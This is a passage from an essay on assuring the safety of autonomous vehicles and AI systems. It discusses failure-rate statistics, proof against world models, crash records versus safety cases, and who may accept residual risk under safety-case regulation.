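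How far the two sides disagree depends on the failure rate they have in mind. Bloomfield and Rushby say that fatal accidents in aircraft and cars should be as rare as 10⁻⁹. If that means per hour, it is far stricter than the record of human drivers. At an average of 30 mph, the American figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 300 times higher. A large fleet can eventually drive enough miles to show statistically that it matches human drivers. But to show a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by the rule of three, it would have to drive about 90 billion miles without a death, and Waymo had driven about 0.3 per cent of that by June 2026. Bloomfield and Rushby are therefore right that statistics alone cannot support the stricter claim.

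The positions have also moved closer together in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby concede in their 2025 paper that a guard for perception may need AI. In their earlier paper, they suggest a separate emergency guard for each kind of driving, such as highways and city traffic, with a learned component to choose between them. They think this choice is simple enough for training and testing to provide adequate assurance. That leaves open which other learned tasks are simple enough, though detecting pedestrians on a busy campus probably is not.

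### Proof against a model of the world

A more ambitious proposal would replace most of this judgement with proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of methods with three parts: a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that proves the AI system satisfies the statement if the model is right. Their "world model" describes how the surroundings respond to the system. For the shuttle, it would be the environment model and the equations for the brakes, not the picture of the surroundings that the vehicle builds from its sensors. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

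Critics such as Andrew Dickson reply that a proof is about symbols, and that no model of the physical world is accurate enough for a strong guarantee proved in the model to hold in reality. Ivanov and colleagues' racing car seems to support them, because the proof assumed that the lidar always detects the wall, but the real lidar sometimes missed it.

For vehicles and robots, the objection is partly right. A model is adequate if it allows everything the real system does, even if it is inaccurate in some details. If the shuttle's real stopping distance varies between 5 and 7 metres, a model that allows anything up to 7 metres is crude but adequate. Engineers can build such models for brakes, motors and the weight of a load and check them by measurement, but they can't do the same for everything a camera might see. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that formal methods can verify small neural networks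 but not ones of the size that vehicles use, and that those larger networks have no formal specification to verify them against.

| System | What a proof could cover | What would remain outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone confined to a block of airspace | It turns back before the boundary in any wind up to a stated speed | Stronger gusts and false satellite positions |
| Industrial robot behind a fence | It stops before someone who opens the gate can reach it | A person who climbs over the fence |
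| Campus shuttle | It stops in time if people and perception errors stay within stated limits | Whether the detector finds everyone |
| Robotaxi in a city | It keeps a safe gap and obeys other rules that engineers can state exactly | Most of perception, and anything people do that the model leaves out |

Dickson's argument is stronger for the entries further down the table. It is stronger still for general-purpose AI, because harm could come through biology or politics, and nobody has equations for either.

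Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal "speculative" and object to it for a different reason. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), they divide the development of critical systems into eight steps and find that guaranteed safe AI addresses three of them: describing the environment, specifying what is safe, and verifying that the system complies. They accept that the other steps may be implicit, but these include analysing hazards and checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, which they count among the hardest steps and the most likely to fail.

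Bloomfield and Rushby support this with the record of aviation. They say no modern aircraft has had an accident because of a failure in verification, even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews, ordinary analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. They attribute the accidents that did happen to incorrect requirements, as in the 737 MAX crashes.

This is a strong argument against expecting too much from proof, but it applies less well to learned systems. Aircraft software passes verification because people wrote it to a specification and can read it. Verification of a neural network may well fail, so better verification tools would fill a gap. Even with those tools, the shuttle's developers would still need another way to anticipate that someone might come down the path on a skateboard.

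### A good record or a good argument

A safety argument may seem unnecessary if a fleet already has fewer crashes than human drivers. A crash count measures what people care about and does not depend on how persuasively a company writes. While deployment waits for a better argument, people continue to die in crashes that the fleet might have prevented. Waymo's injury record now gives this view considerable support, at least in the cities where it operates.

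Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who questioned the fixed parameters in RSS, argues that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough. In his recent work, he asks developers to also address negligent driving, unfair distribution of risk, and rare catastrophes that do not yet appear in the data.

Negligence is about individual acts. A court would not excuse a driver who ran a red light and hit someone because that driver had a better record than most, and Koopman would hold a driverless car to the same standard. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without a known collision, so a crash count alone would have given no reason to correct them. Crash statistics also leave out harms that a vehicle causes without crashing, such as delaying a fire engine. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of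 emergency services.

An average can also hide who bears the risk. SMIRK met its overall limit on missed pedestrians even though most of the extra misses caused by its filter were of one figure, a road worker. If a real fleet had the same fault, total injuries might fall while road workers were in more danger than before. Road workers would also benefit less than the passengers, who chose to ride.

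Rare catastrophes are the hardest to rule out from experience. Suppose, with invented figures, that a very large fleet causes 50 deaths a year where human drivers would have caused 100. Each year there is also a 1 per cent chance that a faulty update reaches every vehicle at once and kills 10,000 people. That adds an average of 100 deaths a year, for a total of 150, so the fleet is more dangerous than the drivers it replaced. But there is a 95 per cent chance that no such update occurs in the first five years, and recorded deaths over that period would then be half what human drivers would have caused.

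Developers can answer much of this by releasing each update to 1 per cent of the vehicles first. If the fault appears quickly, it kills about 100 people instead of 10,000, and the average falls to one death a year. A staged release would miss a fault that appears only after a certain date or a change in the map. Waymo already accepts part of Koopman's position, since it reports injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately and its release criteria cover more than predicted collisions. It also uses its safety case, not its crash record, to judge new software.

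There is also an argument for correcting faults as they appear. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps operating after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect. The improvement depends on a developer noticing the faults and reporting them honestly, as airlines have to. It also means some people will be hurt by faults that later passengers never encounter.

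Critics can fairly ask what to do when Koopman's criteria conflict. A fleet might halve deaths overall and still drive negligently in some unusual situation. Keeping it off the road until the developer has corrected every such fault could lead to more deaths than it prevents. A more practical response would be to restrict the fleet where the fault occurs, for example by keeping it off school routes when pupils arrive and leave. That requires knowing which situations the fault affects, and a crash total does not show this.

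The school bus incidents are awkward for both sides of the debate, because Waymo had a good crash record and a safety case, and neither stopped it from deploying the August 2025 update.

### Who may accept the remaining risk

After the tests and arguments, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The shuttle's passengers can refuse to ride, but a student who has to cross its route can't avoid the risk and may not know that anyone decided to accept it. Writing about AI systems in general, Bloomfield and Rushby ask who decides which risks are tolerable, and under what circumstances. They do not think existing safety frameworks answer this question well enough.

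Early deployment makes the problem worse. Koopman objects that "bootstrapping", in which a fleet grows as its record of safe operation grows, exposes early adopters to greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree about the exposure but consider it ethically sound if developers have good prior evidence and the risk is tolerable from the start. Their reply applies better to people who adopt the technology than to people who only live near it. Residents of the first few cities bear more of the uncertainty, and everyone else benefits from what developers learn there.

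British law offers one way to decide when a risk is low enough. Companies must reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which Hopkins explains as taking every effective precaution unless its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Suppose a second radar would cost £20,000 per shuttle and prevent one death for every 1,000 shuttles over their working lives. That is £20 million for each death prevented, or ten times the benefit if the authorities value preventing a death at £2 million. Whether ten times is grossly disproportionate is a matter of judgement, and Hopkins calls the test "inherently vague". Courts often look to good industry practice, but this helps little when an industry has only a few companies.

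The duty does help in one way, by giving the people who write a safety case a reason to look for evidence that the system is unsafe. Under this kind of law, a company cannot defend itself merely by showing that it followed a process for identifying hazards if a reasonable operator would have found the hazard it missed, but a court usually examines the safety case after somebody has been hurt.

Under Habli and colleagues' BIG argument, developers would involve the people affected earlier and explain their trade-offs in terms that those people, or representatives such as regulators, can understand and accept. On the campus, ending the service at dusk would protect wheelchair users whom the detector might miss in the dark, but it would also leave some wheelchair users without a way home. The developers can estimate both effects, but they have no special authority to choose between them, and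 they would do better to start by meeting with disabled students than by calculating risk.

Offshore oil regulation gives the people at risk a formal role in the safety case. Hopkins lists employee participation among the basic features of safety case regulation: companies must involve their workers in developing the case, and inspectors must consult elected worker representatives when they visit. Unions often complain that this arrangement doesn't work well, but a warehouse could adopt it for mobile robots fairly easily, since the people at risk work in one place and may already have representatives. Pedestrians in a city are harder to represent. An elected local council is probably the nearest equivalent, but under the American arrangements it may have no power to refuse a fleet.

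A regulator can accept risk on the public's behalf only if it can reject a safety case. Hopkins argues that safety case rules have worked well only where the regulator is competent, independent and well funded. Its staff must be able to talk to a company's risk managers as equals, which means paying them much more than inspectors usually earn. They must also visit to check that the controls described in the case are in place. Otherwise, approval may "degenerate into a rubber stamp exercise". In the United States, no federal official has to approve a safety case before a driverless car goes on sale, so defenders of safety cases there cannot reply to Leveson that a strong regulator will correct bias in the case. The UN rules at least provide an assessor, although few countries yet have many people who can judge evidence about a neural network.

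Confidentiality makes it even harder for outsiders to judge a safety case. Aurora, for example, publishes only the claims in its case, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence. Companies have some good reasons for keeping cases confidential, since a full case would reveal designs to competitors and weaknesses to attackers. But confidentiality also hampers research. Habli and colleagues list the shortage of public safety cases and the difficulty of sharing data among the reasons nobody knows how well such cases work.

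An independent reviewer with full access could judge the evidence without publishing it. The reviewer would need the freedom to publish an unfavourable conclusion, and would be more credible if the company did not choose or pay them. Companies could also publish more without revealing how their software works. For the shuttle, the operator could post each main claim, the threshold at which it would consider the claim false, and the latest count. Students could then see, for example, that the operator claims there will be no more than two fast runners in 30 days and that there were five last month. They would still need an expert to tell them whether two was the right limit.
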